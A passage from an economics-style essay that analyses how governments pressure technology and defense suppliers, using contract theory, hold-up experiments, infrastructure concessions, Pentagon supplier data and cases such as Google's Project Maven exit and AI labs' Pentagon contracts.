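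Nearly 900 people eventually signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But the employees could not bind their employers, and neither company risked losing anything like a guild membership if it broke with Anthropic. OpenAI soon made its own deal.

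### Offers that divide the suppliers

Economists have studied the strategy that the employees accused the government of using. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, considers a buyer or seller, called the principal, who makes offers to several other parties, called agents, when each agent's decision affects the rest. An agent accepts if:

uᵢ(x) − tᵢ ≥ uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ)

The left side is what agent *i* gets by accepting, which is the value *u* it gets from everyone's trades with the principal, *x*, minus its payment *t*. The right side is what the agent would get by refusing while all the others accept. The principal only needs to make the two sides equal for each agent, so it keeps the total gains from all the deals minus the sum of the agents' refusal payoffs. It can therefore profit either by creating more value or by lowering what agents get if they refuse.

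In one of Segal's examples, a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. Each customer who signs makes a competitor less likely to enter the market, which hurts the customers who do not sign. When signing hurts those who do not sign, the party offering the contracts tends to make more deals than would be best for the parties as a group.

This waste disappears if the principal can make its deal with each agent depend on how all the others respond. The principal offers the most valuable set of deals and threatens anyone who refuses with "the harshest possible punishment," which in Segal's model means arranging the other agents' deals to hurt the one who refused. Everyone accepts, so the principal never carries out the threat. Segal counts only the gains of the parties to the contracts and leaves out the people whom a surveillance ban protects, which limits how far the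 result can be used to defend coercion.

A principal can also win the agents over one at a time. Imagine two AI firms that each earn 20 from government work and would lose 30 by dropping their restrictions. If both refuse, the government cannot manage without them, so it renews the old contracts. If only one refuses, it loses its work to the other and suffers a penalty of 40. Each firm's payoff is:

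| | If its rival refuses | If its rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| The firm refuses | 20 | −40 |
| The firm yields | 10 | −10 |

Each firm wants to refuse if it expects its rival to refuse, and to yield if it expects its rival to yield. The penalty makes each firm's decision depend on its rival's. Without it, a firm that refused alone would get 0, which is better than the −10 it would get by yielding, so both firms would refuse regardless of what they expected the other to do.

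Suppose the government now offers the first firm a bonus of 11 for yielding. The firm gets 21 instead of 20 if its rival refuses, and 1 instead of −40 if its rival yields, so it takes the offer either way. The second firm sees this and yields without a bonus, because losing 10 is better than losing 40. The government has used a bonus of 11 to remove restrictions that were worth 60 to the two firms together. The firms end up with 1 and −10, when each would have had 20 if both had refused. The bonus could also be a larger share of the work or permission to keep some safeguards.

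Segal (2003) studied this strategy, known as divide and conquer, in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examining what changes if the principal must offer everyone the same contracts. Chan extended the idea in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* to a large class of cases in which the principal ranks the agents and brings them in by rank. In Genicot and Ray's model in *Contracts and Externalities* (2003), the first agents to sign get good terms, and later ones get little more than the worst they could expect without a contract. Agents can sometimes hold out for a long time, but they eventually give in.

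Divide and conquer may fail if the firms cannot see each other's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that it can work when offers are public but not when they are private, assuming that a firm's beliefs about its rivals' offers do not change when it gets an unexpected offer. A government that wants to divide its suppliers therefore has a reason to announce the first deal, even if it keeps the contract secret.

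The strategy also fails against a firm that values its restrictions highly enough. If the second firm would lose more than 60 by yielding, it would refuse even after its rival had yielded. The government would then have to punish it and give its work to the rival, so divide and conquer would produce a composition effect.

### "If we refuse, someone worse will do it"

A firm that yields can defend itself with an argument from replaceability, saying that a less careful company would otherwise have done the work. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it and save nine, so she saves only one extra life a week by taking it. The argument depends on competition for the job, since she would make a much bigger difference if nobody else wanted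 it.

The chance that a rival would replace a firm is a much better reason for the firm to keep working for the government with its restrictions than to give them up. Suppose a firm that has dropped its restrictions would do 8 units of harm through its government work, and a careless rival would do 10. If the rival is certain to step in, the firm prevents 2 units of harm by staying. If there is only a 70% chance that anyone steps in, leaving leads to an expected harm of 7 units, so the firm should leave. Staying does less harm only if the chance is above 80%. But if the firm could keep its restrictions and do only 3 units of harm, staying would be better at any chance above 30%.

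Governments make the same argument about selling weapons. British politicians defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen by claiming that the sales gave Britain influence, which it used more benignly than other suppliers would. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, describes three things that might have happened if Britain had not sold the weapons. Another country might have supplied similar weapons and gained similar influence, or nobody might have replaced Britain, in which case the Saudis might have fought on as they liked or had to fight less. The argument looks weakest if they would have had to fight less. Even if another supplier would have replaced Britain, the argument works only if Britain used its influence well, and Christensen concludes that it did not plausibly achieve enough good to make up for the harm.

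An AI firm that makes this argument should therefore be able to say what it would do with its influence. OpenAI, for example, wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the Pentagon used its models and advise on the risks, according to Axios' source. But a firm that has just yielded to a threat may struggle to get officials to take its advice.

How quickly a replacement could take over also matters. *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth* (Defense One, 2023), by researchers at the Stimson Center, a think tank, argues that countries cannot easily change arms suppliers. Some advanced weapons have only one producer, and buyers have built their training and maintenance around the equipment they already own. An AI model is easier to replace than a tank, but an agency still has to test the new model and connect it to its classified systems. If that takes six months,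 the firm that left has prevented whatever it objected to for that long, along with any good its model was doing.

Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference* that replacing one person starts a chain, because the replacement leaves other work undone. Similarly, a rival that moves its best engineers to Pentagon work has fewer for its other customers, which could have good or bad effects. Such complications led the career advice organization 80,000 Hours to retreat from its earlier enthusiasm for the replaceability argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that people need a much more detailed analysis to be confident that replaceability makes their impact small.

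AI suppliers can also make the prediction "someone else will do it" come true by acting on it. In the example with two firms, each may yield because it expects the other to, and both will be right. If both had expected the other to refuse, both could have kept their restrictions. The prediction is sound only if another supplier would do the work whatever this firm decides, which is easier to believe when a company with no restrictions already has an adequate model.

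## Experiments and field studies on hold-up

In the simplest version of hold-up theory, people care only about money, and nobody makes an investment that a partner could later exploit. Economists have tested this prediction by paying students to play buyers and sellers, and many of the students invested anyway. Field studies of weapons contracts and public services show how companies and governments behave when much more money is at stake.

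### Promises worked better than threats

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) ran their experiment with business and economics students in Stockholm. A seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor (less than $8) to create 100 kronor. The buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, both got nothing and the seller lost the 60 kronor. The players were anonymous and each pair met only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

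A selfish seller would accept even one krona at the end, since the alternative is nothing. A selfish buyer would therefore offer no more than that, and a seller who expected this would not invest. In two versions of the experiment, one player could send the other a written message. These messages should make no difference, because neither player has to honor what they say.

| | No messages | Seller could write | Buyer could write |
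|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Sellers who invested (theory predicts 0%) | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to sellers who invested | 49 | 63 | 70 |
| Average profit of sellers who invested | −13 | −6 | 9 |

Without messages, the most common offer was 80, which repays the seller's 60 and splits the remaining 40 equally. But some buyers offered almost nothing, and sellers who invested lost money on average. The other 26 sellers did not invest, so each of those pairs missed a combined gain of 40 kronor. Hold-up was therefore a problem in Stockholm, though a smaller one than the theory predicts.

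More sellers invested when one side could send messages, although the increase was statistically significant only when the sellers sent them. Buyers used their messages to make promises. Ten investments followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80, and the buyers kept their promise every time. Sellers often used their messages to make threats. Nine warned that they would reject any offer below a certain figure. Five of the buyers offered less anyway, and four of those five sellers accepted, including one who took 30 after threatening to refuse anything under 80.

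Ellingsen and Johannesson think a sense of fairness explains the difference. A preference for fair outcomes gives a buyer an extra reason to keep a promise to split the gain equally, but it gives a seller a reason not to carry out a threat, because rejecting the offer leaves the seller with a loss of 60 and the buyer with none. They added that threats might work differently when the stronger party makes them, as when a kidnapper threatens a hostage. The Pentagon was the stronger party in its dispute with Anthropic, so we can't infer from the weakness of the sellers' threats how suppliers will respond to a government's.

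*Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), by the same economists, tested more even bargaining, where neither side could make the other a final offer. Without communication, few people invested and the players often failed to agree. Messages from one side helped, and investors did at least as well when the buyer wrote as when they wrote themselves.

Economists have also suggested that people invest because they want a good reputation, or because their partners cannot see how much they invested. Bruttel and Eisenkopf concluded from earlier experiments that these explanations are not enough, and that concern for other people plays a major role. If so, a government that publicly punishes a supplier may discourage investment more than the size of the penalty suggests, because other suppliers may stop expecting fair treatment.

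### Rigid contracts and flexible ones

A contract can encourage investment even if the parties are free to renegotiate it. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants in which one person's investment made the product more valuable to the other. Option contracts, which give one side the right to trade on terms set in advance, significantly improved the incentive to invest. Standard theory predicts no such effect when the two can renegotiate, since they will bargain again after the investment. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that people treat the contract as a reference point for what each side deserves.

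*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested how a contract affects the quality of the work, using 328 students in Zurich. Each buyer chose between a rigid contract, which fixed the price, and a flexible one, which let the buyer choose the price later from a range. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction. The product cost the seller 20 to make in good times, which had an 80% chance of occurring, and 80 in bad times. The fixed price was always too low to cover the higher cost, so in bad times only a flexible contract allowed trade.

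After learning the price, the seller chose the quality. Low quality reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100. It also cost the seller 5 more than normal quality, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. If all sellers were like that, buyers would expect to earn 93 from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one, and would always choose the flexible one.

Buyers earned an average of 69 from flexible contracts and 78 from rigid ones. In good times, sellers delivered normal quality under 94% of rigid contracts but only 75% of flexible ones, even though buyers with flexible contracts paid about 10 more. According to Fehr and colleagues, a seller who gets 51 feels cheated if the contract allowed up to 140, while a seller who agreed to a fixed price of 41 gets what they expected. When the researchers lowered the top of the price range to 95, the share of flexible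 contracts under which sellers delivered normal quality in bad times rose from 70% to 95%.

Rigid contracts are not always better for the buyer, since bad times were rare in this experiment. They also worked less well when a random draw set the same prices instead of an auction, with the share of normal quality falling from 94% to 84%. Fehr and colleagues concluded that sellers accept a low price more readily if they have competed for it. Erlei and Reinhold agree in *To Choose or Not to Choose* that the results support the view that a fixed price acts as a reference point. In a later experiment by Fehr and colleagues, contracts still shaped what people felt entitled to, even when the two sides could make informal agreements or revise the contract.

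An "any lawful use" term makes a contract flexible in this sense, because the buyer can choose from many uses later. A usage restriction narrows that range, as the lower ceiling did in Zurich. A supplier that gives up a restriction under threat may therefore do the minimum on everything the contract leaves open, including safety testing. This terms effect could make the work less safe even though the same firm does it. This is a conjecture, since the Zurich sellers cared about a price and nobody threatened them. Managers can also stop a company's staff from acting on a grudge, although the staff of an AI company can resign.

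### The price of becoming dependent

The composition effect depends on whether firms enter government work at all. Engel and Helland (2020), in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, tested whether people avoid deals that put them at someone else's mercy. They gave 200 students in Bonn the right to enter a deal that paid 100 with 80% probability and 10 otherwise, for an average of 82. Each student named the lowest price at which they would sell that right, so a lower price meant a stronger wish to avoid the deal.

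In the first part of the experiment, chance alone decided the payment. In the second part, some students faced another participant who could take 90 from them if their luck was bad. That participant might choose not to take the money, so this deal was worth at least as much as the first. But the students asked for less to give it up. They were more reluctant to risk a deliberate harm than an equal loss from bad luck.

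Only about a quarter of participants showed this extra reluctance. It also disappeared on average in a version closer to real contracts, in which two students were matched in advance and both chose to enter the deal, knowing that either might be able to exploit the other.

If companies vary as much as students do in how strongly they dislike being exploited, a threat will drive away only some of them. But the students who disliked being exploited were not necessarily more careful than the rest, and a company that hates being pushed around may have no interest in AI safety. The experiment supports the claim that some firms would stay away, but it provides no evidence on whether less safety-minded firms would replace them.

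Engel and Helland also describe two earlier experiments on what makes people willing to start a deal. In one, the risk of hold-up deterred trade only if the other side had considerable bargaining power. In the other, people were much more willing to go ahead if they could punish a partner who cheated them, at a small cost to themselves. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a supplier invests again once it can damage the government as much as the government can damage it.

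### What the Air Force put in writing

Companies that sell weapons can protect themselves by settling more of the terms in advance, but this takes time and money. Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, studied how the US Air Force and its engine makers set prices. They concluded that the two sides left their contracts incomplete on purpose, weighing the time and money needed to specify more terms against the risk that one side would exploit the gaps.

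Reynolds had already examined the question in *Relational Contract* (1989), a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised. Using 44 observations from 13 contracts with two companies, Reynolds measured how firmly each contract fixed the price at the start. Reynolds judged a company's reputation by its litigated disputes and technological uncertainty by the number of proposed engineering changes. The parties left the price more open when the work lay further in the future or the technology was less certain, and fixed it more firmly when the company had a worse reputation.

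Reynolds compared this to hiring a builder. A customer may let an honest builder work out the price of later changes, but will want detailed rules from one known for overcharging.

The parties to an AI contract have reasons both to leave terms open and to write them down. The models change every few months, which makes it risky to fix much in advance, but a supplier that has watched the government punish a rival will want more in writing. This claim about suppliers extends Reynolds's finding, because the thesis measured the reputation of the companies, not that of the Air Force. The data also come only from contracts that the two companies signed, so they cannot show whether other firms stayed out of the business.

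### Governments that changed the deal

The best field evidence on governments that change terms after a company has invested comes from concessions, in which a government lets a company run a service such as a water system or a toll road, usually for 20 to 30 years, and keep what the customers pay. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) covers 307 transport and water concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico from 1989 to 2000. The parties renegotiated 162 of them, after an average of only three and a half years. Companies asked for some of these renegotiations, so the total doesn't measure how often governments broke their promises.

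Some governments clearly broke their promises. In the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, the government cut the tolls on a private road shortly before an election. In Limeira, also in Brazil, the water company's contract provided for automatic price adjustments, but the mayor refused to allow them and said the previous administration had signed an unfair deal. In the Argentine province of Tucumán, a new government took office in 1995 and tried to limit price increases that its predecessor had accepted. The company abandoned the concession the next year.

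The Stockholm buyers kept every promise, but each had made the promise personally and had to act on it minutes later. A government's promise often comes due when someone else is in office. In Guasch and colleagues' model, a government that stays in power keeps its word, and only a newly elected one reopens the contract.

They then looked for features that made a government more likely to renegotiate. These effects are hard to measure because a government that plans to break a contract may also write it differently. They therefore used data on how common each contract feature was in other countries at the time, which should not depend on that government's plans. Governments were less likely to reopen a contract if a regulator was already in place when they awarded it. An experienced and independent regulator mattered most where institutions were weak and the risk of expropriation was high.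 Price caps, which limit what a company may charge, made renegotiation more likely.

Guasch and colleagues argue that the fear of such treatment can keep investors away or make them demand higher returns. Customers pay for the higher returns. In Buenos Aires, for example, the regulator let the water company raise its prices by 3.5% for every percentage point added to its cost of capital. A threatened AI supplier might likewise stay in government work and charge more for it, which would be neither a composition effect nor a terms effect. Private investment in Latin American infrastructure fell far below its 1997 peak, but governments were slowing their programs at the same time, so the fall does not measure how many investors were scared off.

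The economist Raymond Vernon named this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, describing foreign mining and oil companies. Before a mine exists, the country needs the company's money and skill, so the company can demand good terms. Once the mine is running, the company cannot take it away, so the government can raise taxes or seize it. When Stephen Kobrin tested the idea on manufacturers in developing countries in 1987, he did not find that companies steadily lost power in the same way. A factory often needs its parent company's newest technology, which the host government cannot seize along with the building. In this respect, an AI supplier is more like the factory's parent company than the mining company.

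China's campaign against its own technology companies involved businesses closer to AI. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin. The following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Software is easier to move than a water system, but these companies' customers were in China, so leaving was hardly an option. The campaign may have discouraged some people from starting or funding new companies, for fear of becoming the next target, and encouraged others who saw an opening once the giants were restrained. Pandemic lockdowns and new limits on foreign share listings affected the same founders and investors at about the same time, so the effect of the punishments is difficult to isolate.

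### Students, toll roads and AI companies

In both laboratory and field studies, people hold back, or ask for more money, when they expect someone to exploit them later. But they hold back less than the simplest theory predicts. A third of the Stockholm sellers invested with no protection, and companies signed hundreds of concessions with governments that could change the rules. The companies may have been paid enough to take the risk, but the students who invested without any messages lost money on average.

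The students in Bonn took home an average of about €19, and someone who gives up a few euros for fairness might not give up a billion. A company's directors also answer to shareholders. But large stakes do not make everyone act on money alone. Anthropic kept two restrictions even though it expected to lose far more than its Pentagon contract.

The concessions involve realistic sums, but a water company cannot move its pipes to another city, whereas an AI company can reassign its engineers and chips to other customers. The AI company therefore has less to lose from hold-up over what it built for the government, and it can leave more easily. This advantage shrinks if the government targets the company's commercial business, which is harder to move out of reach.

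American companies also have stronger courts than many of the concession holders did. That should make them more willing to invest, because a company that expects to win in court has less to fear from a threat. The protection is weaker if the case takes years. Argentina had signed treaties that let foreign investors take disputes to international arbitration, yet most of the concessions it awarded before its 2001 economic crisis were still being renegotiated in 2005. If an AI company had to wait that long to win back the right to sell a model, the model would be obsolete.

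## Technology firms that entered, left or were forced into defense and intelligence work

Companies were leaving the American defense market long before the government punished an AI supplier. Showing that coercion drives firms away therefore requires knowing how many leave anyway, and why. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary suppliers, from missile makers to hotels. Only a few technology firms have openly refused what the government wanted. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the case most similar to the 2026 dispute.

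### A market that was already shrinking

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of America's weapons makers to dinner at the Pentagon and told them most of their companies would not survive. With the Cold War over, the budget could support only about one main contractor for each type of equipment. The government would not stop them from merging, as Dubach (2026) recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

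The number of large companies leading aerospace and defense programs fell from 51 to 5, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). It also counted the American suppliers of each type of weapon:

| | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
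| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Pentagon transformed the weapons industry within a few years without coercion, by telling suppliers that it would buy less. This worked because the suppliers depended on the Pentagon. Lockheed Martin still gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts. Dubach puts Anthropic's share at about 2%, so the company would lose little revenue if the government simply stopped buying from it.

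The number of smaller suppliers has also fallen. Bresler and Bresler (2026), in *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?*, counted 67,797 firms with direct Pentagon contracts in fiscal year 2015 and 48,035 in 2024, although annual spending rose from $275 billion to $462 billion. Over that period, 59,189 firms won their first contract and 94,849 dropped out. The remaining firms often win work without competition. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2025, $97 billion went to 7,294 companies that each got at least 90% of their Army, Navy or Air Force money this way.

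The count of firms that dropped out is too high because it includes every firm that had an earlier contract but none in 2024, even those still bidding. Hyatt and Everhart (2024), in *The “Shrinking” Defense Industrial Base*, surveyed about 45,000 contractors that appeared to have left and found that many had not. They concluded that such counts are probably inflated by about 50%, though this estimate is rough because only about 1% of their emails got a response.

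New defense suppliers often leave quickly. In Bresler and Bresler's data, nearly a third lasted less than 12 months, and more than 43% left within about a year. Some of these departures mean little, since about 15% of suppliers that lasted a single year were hotels where the military had stayed.

Older figures show that few firms stay in the defense market for a decade. In *New Entrants and Small Business Graduation in the Market for Federal Contracts*, Cohen and Sanders (2018) followed firms that entered from 2001 to 2006. Of the 2001 entrants, 72% were still there after three years, 55% after five and 14% after ten. For the 2006 entrants, the figures were 53%, 39% and 6%. The decline between the two groups may not be real, because Cohen and Sanders could match only about 2% of the firms in the contract database to registration records. They also give the same sample size for five years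 in a row, which looks like a mistake.

Suppliers often enter and leave defense and intelligence work, so one that leaves after the government punishes a rival may have been about to leave anyway. Its departure is better evidence of coercion if it had been winning work and says it left because of the punishment.

### Why suppliers leave or stay away

In 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 12 innovative companies why they did not usually sell to the Pentagon. GAO's report, *Military Acquisitions* (2017, GAO-17-644), lists six deterrents they cited: complicated procedures, long delays, unstable budgets, inexperienced contracting staff, contract terms that only governments use, and fear of losing control of their intellectual property.

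One company found that bidding for a Pentagon contract took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars, while preparing a commercial contract for a similar product took three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars.

Special terms can include federal accounting rules that a commercial company would not otherwise need to follow. The dispute over intellectual property is a hold-up problem for both sides. A company that paid for its own research fears that the Pentagon will demand the technical data and let a competitor use it. The Pentagon fears that, without the data, only the original supplier will be able to maintain what it has bought. The Department of Defense reported in 2022 that some suppliers had used their control of data in this way to limit competition.

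Hyatt and Everhart's survey suggests that such frustrations drive out many suppliers, though far from all. Of the 679 contractors that confirmed they no longer had a direct contract and explained why, 24% had stopped bidding because they disliked something about working with the Pentagon. Another 19% were still bidding but had not won anything recently. For 11%, the contract was for a single job, and for another 11%, the Pentagon had stopped asking for what they sold. Another 9% now worked only as subcontractors.

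Neither moral objections nor government retaliation appears among the main reasons, even though Hyatt and Everhart read the written answers and added categories for themes they had missed. Either motive may still have played a part in a few cases. Three-quarters of the respondents were firms with less than $5 million in annual revenue, and a small parts maker has less reason than an AI company to worry about how the military will use its product.

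Companies' complaints have changed little since GAO's interviews. Schwartz told Congress in *Statement of Moshe Schwartz* (2026) that 56% of companies in a recent industry poll named paperwork and the buying process as the hardest part of dealing with the government. One contractor with an annual budget of $3 million spent $100,000 on a cybersecurity certification and expected to spend another $100,000 on the audit. Hegseth called the Pentagon "impossible to deal with" and "a bad customer" on February 9, 2026, eighteen days before he ordered Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

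Because of these ordinary costs, a government that is already a difficult customer can drive a firm away by threatening a smaller penalty. In the earlier example of three firms, the strict firm had a margin of 20 and stayed in the market until refusing would cost it more than 40. If paperwork cuts its margin to 10, it leaves once refusing would cost more than 20.

### What brought new firms in

The Pentagon has tried to attract commercial technology companies by making it easier to sell to the military. In 2015 it set up what is now the Defense Innovation Unit, which aimed to reach agreements with companies within 60 days. The unit uses "other transactions," agreements that avoid many standard procurement rules. OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon award in 2025 was an agreement of this kind.

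Bresler and Bresler found that other transaction agreements account for a negligible share of new suppliers' first contracts. They also rated 83% of new suppliers as traditional rather than innovative, but their scoring system would miss some important firms. The system gives three points for a small-business research award, up to three for other transaction agreements, and one each for selling software and selling a commercial product. A leading AI company that sold its normal product through a standard contract could score two points out of ten and be rated traditional.

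Stronger evidence on what attracts technology firms comes from the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds early research by small companies. The Air Force traditionally held competitions for very specific products, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. Around 2018 it added an Open competition, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

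*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded those ranked above a cutoff. Firms that barely won should be much like firms that barely lost, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before.

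Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a Pentagon contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, equal to 69% of the sample average. It raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. A traditional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it made the winner more likely to get another award from the same program, which Howell and colleagues saw as a sign that the program kept funding the same firms.

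The Open competition also attracted younger firms, which were less likely to have had a defense contract and more often based in places like Silicon Valley. Anduril, a startup that makes drones and other military technology, won an Open award in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

But the new applicants explain only part of the program's success. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to the traditional competitions. Howell and colleagues found that changing the rules attracted new firms, which is something like a composition effect, and also changed what existing applicants did, which is something like a terms effect.

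One study found that the Air Force got more out of companies by letting them decide what to offer, and it did so without threats. The study measured contracts, investment and patents, which don't show whether a firm is careful. It also covered small firms that wanted government money, so it isn't evidence of whether better procedures would keep a large AI company as a supplier if the company objects to how the military uses its product.

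### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to use AI to analyze drone video, because its cameras recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google provided some of the algorithms, working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Google executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

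In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned, while AI News (2019) put the number at a dozen or more. Google soon said it would not renew the contract. On June 7, it published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

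Google never intended to leave military work altogether. On the day of the pledge, the head of its cloud business, Greene (2018), wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that it would keep working with the government on cybersecurity, office software and health care. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to its principles. Still, in October 2018, Google declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

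The military kept using Google's algorithms after Google's exit from Project Maven. It used them in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review by Kraus (2026) of a book on the project. The Maven team then continued to use them while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its work on Maven.

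Anduril had won a Maven contract by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Microsoft started Maven work worth $30 million that year, and Amazon started work worth $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Together, the Microsoft and Amazon deals were worth more than five times the figure Google's executives had used to play down their own contract.

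Palantir is the best-known replacement for Google on Maven, though it did not simply take over Google's job. In 2018, Maven's director had already begun working with Palantir and others on a platform to combine data, video and objects detected by AI. Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System, which the military now uses to choose and strike targets. Someone who worked on Maven said the project "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business seemed to be winding down. By May 2025, the limit on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

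Other firms took over Google's work on Maven within a year or two of its exit. It is hard to tell whether they were less careful than Google, because none of the AI safety frameworks that companies publish today existed in 2018, and Google had no public ban on weapons work until the protest forced it to write one. Google's participation also had not guaranteed a reliable system. In Maven's early days, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, and special operations troops in Somalia found it so useless that they disconnected it.

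In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the protest at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. His claim assumes that the protest caused a long delay and that the software would have recognized the civilians in time. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, so any delay was not obvious, though the project might have grown faster with Google's full support. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people who say military AI will save lives never explain how.

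Google's ban on weapons work lasted less than seven years. Google had returned to large military contracts by 2022, when the Pentagon chose it as one of four companies to share a major cloud contract. In February 2025, Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles, Fortune (2025) reported. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments build AI that "supports national security." A year later, Google was among the companies willing to give the Pentagon the broader terms that Anthropic refused.

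The protest worked as long as Google's leaders feared losing staff more than they wanted the contract. Nothing was in place to preserve their pledge once that changed. The company later bid for military work without a government having to threaten it, which suggests that waiting and offering more contracts may have been enough to bring it back.

### The AI labs enter

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

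Anthropic reached classified networks first. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would offer Claude on those networks, and Claude went on to power the language features of the Maven Smart System. Palantir, which had gained much from Google's departure from Maven, brought a company known for its caution into the same project. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million.

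Dubach argues that money will turn AI companies into defense contractors. The Pentagon's AI budget was $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025, and it requested $13.4 billion for the next year, although that figure also covers autonomous systems. Security clearances take an average of 243 days, and once a company has cleared staff and a model on classified networks, both sides find it hard to separate.

Money alone does not explain why the labs entered defense work. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is less than 1% of the roughly $14 billion in annual revenue that Dubach reports for early 2026. The labs may have hoped for much larger contracts later, but their leaders also said that democracies should have the best AI, and Amodei wanted to keep serving the Pentagon even as it threatened him.

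By mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks, and all three were working for the Pentagon. The military had therefore gained safety-minded suppliers without coercing anyone. The Pentagon initially accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions, and the later dispute over them is poor evidence of whether careful firms are willing to take on defense work.

### Yahoo, Qwest and Apple

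Some technology companies have come under direct pressure from the government, but over access to their customers' data instead of military contracts.

In 2007, the government ordered Yahoo to hand over communications of foreign intelligence targets without an individual warrant for each one. Yahoo refused and challenged the orders before the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance. After Yahoo lost in 2008, the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the company began to comply while it appealed. A higher court ruled against it in August 2008. In June 2013, The New York Times identified Yahoo as the company in the case, and the threatened fines became public when officials released the records in 2014.

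Yahoo continued to provide data under surveillance orders. In 2016, journalists reported that it had secretly searched its users' incoming email for American intelligence in 2015, and that its security chief had left over the decision. Yahoo called the account misleading. If the reports were right, Yahoo had once fought the government in court but later did more for it than some of the company's senior staff could accept. This looks like a terms effect, although nobody knows whether the threatened fines influenced Yahoo's later choices.

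The case of Qwest, a Denver telephone company, would be closer to Anthropic's if its former chief executive's account were true. Joseph Nacchio said that in February 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) asked Qwest to join a program he considered illegal. He refused, and he claimed that the agency then punished Qwest by denying it other work. Losing that work would be punishment if the NSA withheld unrelated contracts because of his refusal, but not if it chose better bids.

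Nacchio had a strong reason to tell this story, because he was on trial for insider trading and argued that he had expected secret government contracts to improve Qwest's revenue when he sold his shares. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in 2007. No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated. Qwest remained a government contractor after 2001, and in March 2007 it won a place alongside AT&T and Verizon on a major contract to provide telecommunications to federal agencies.

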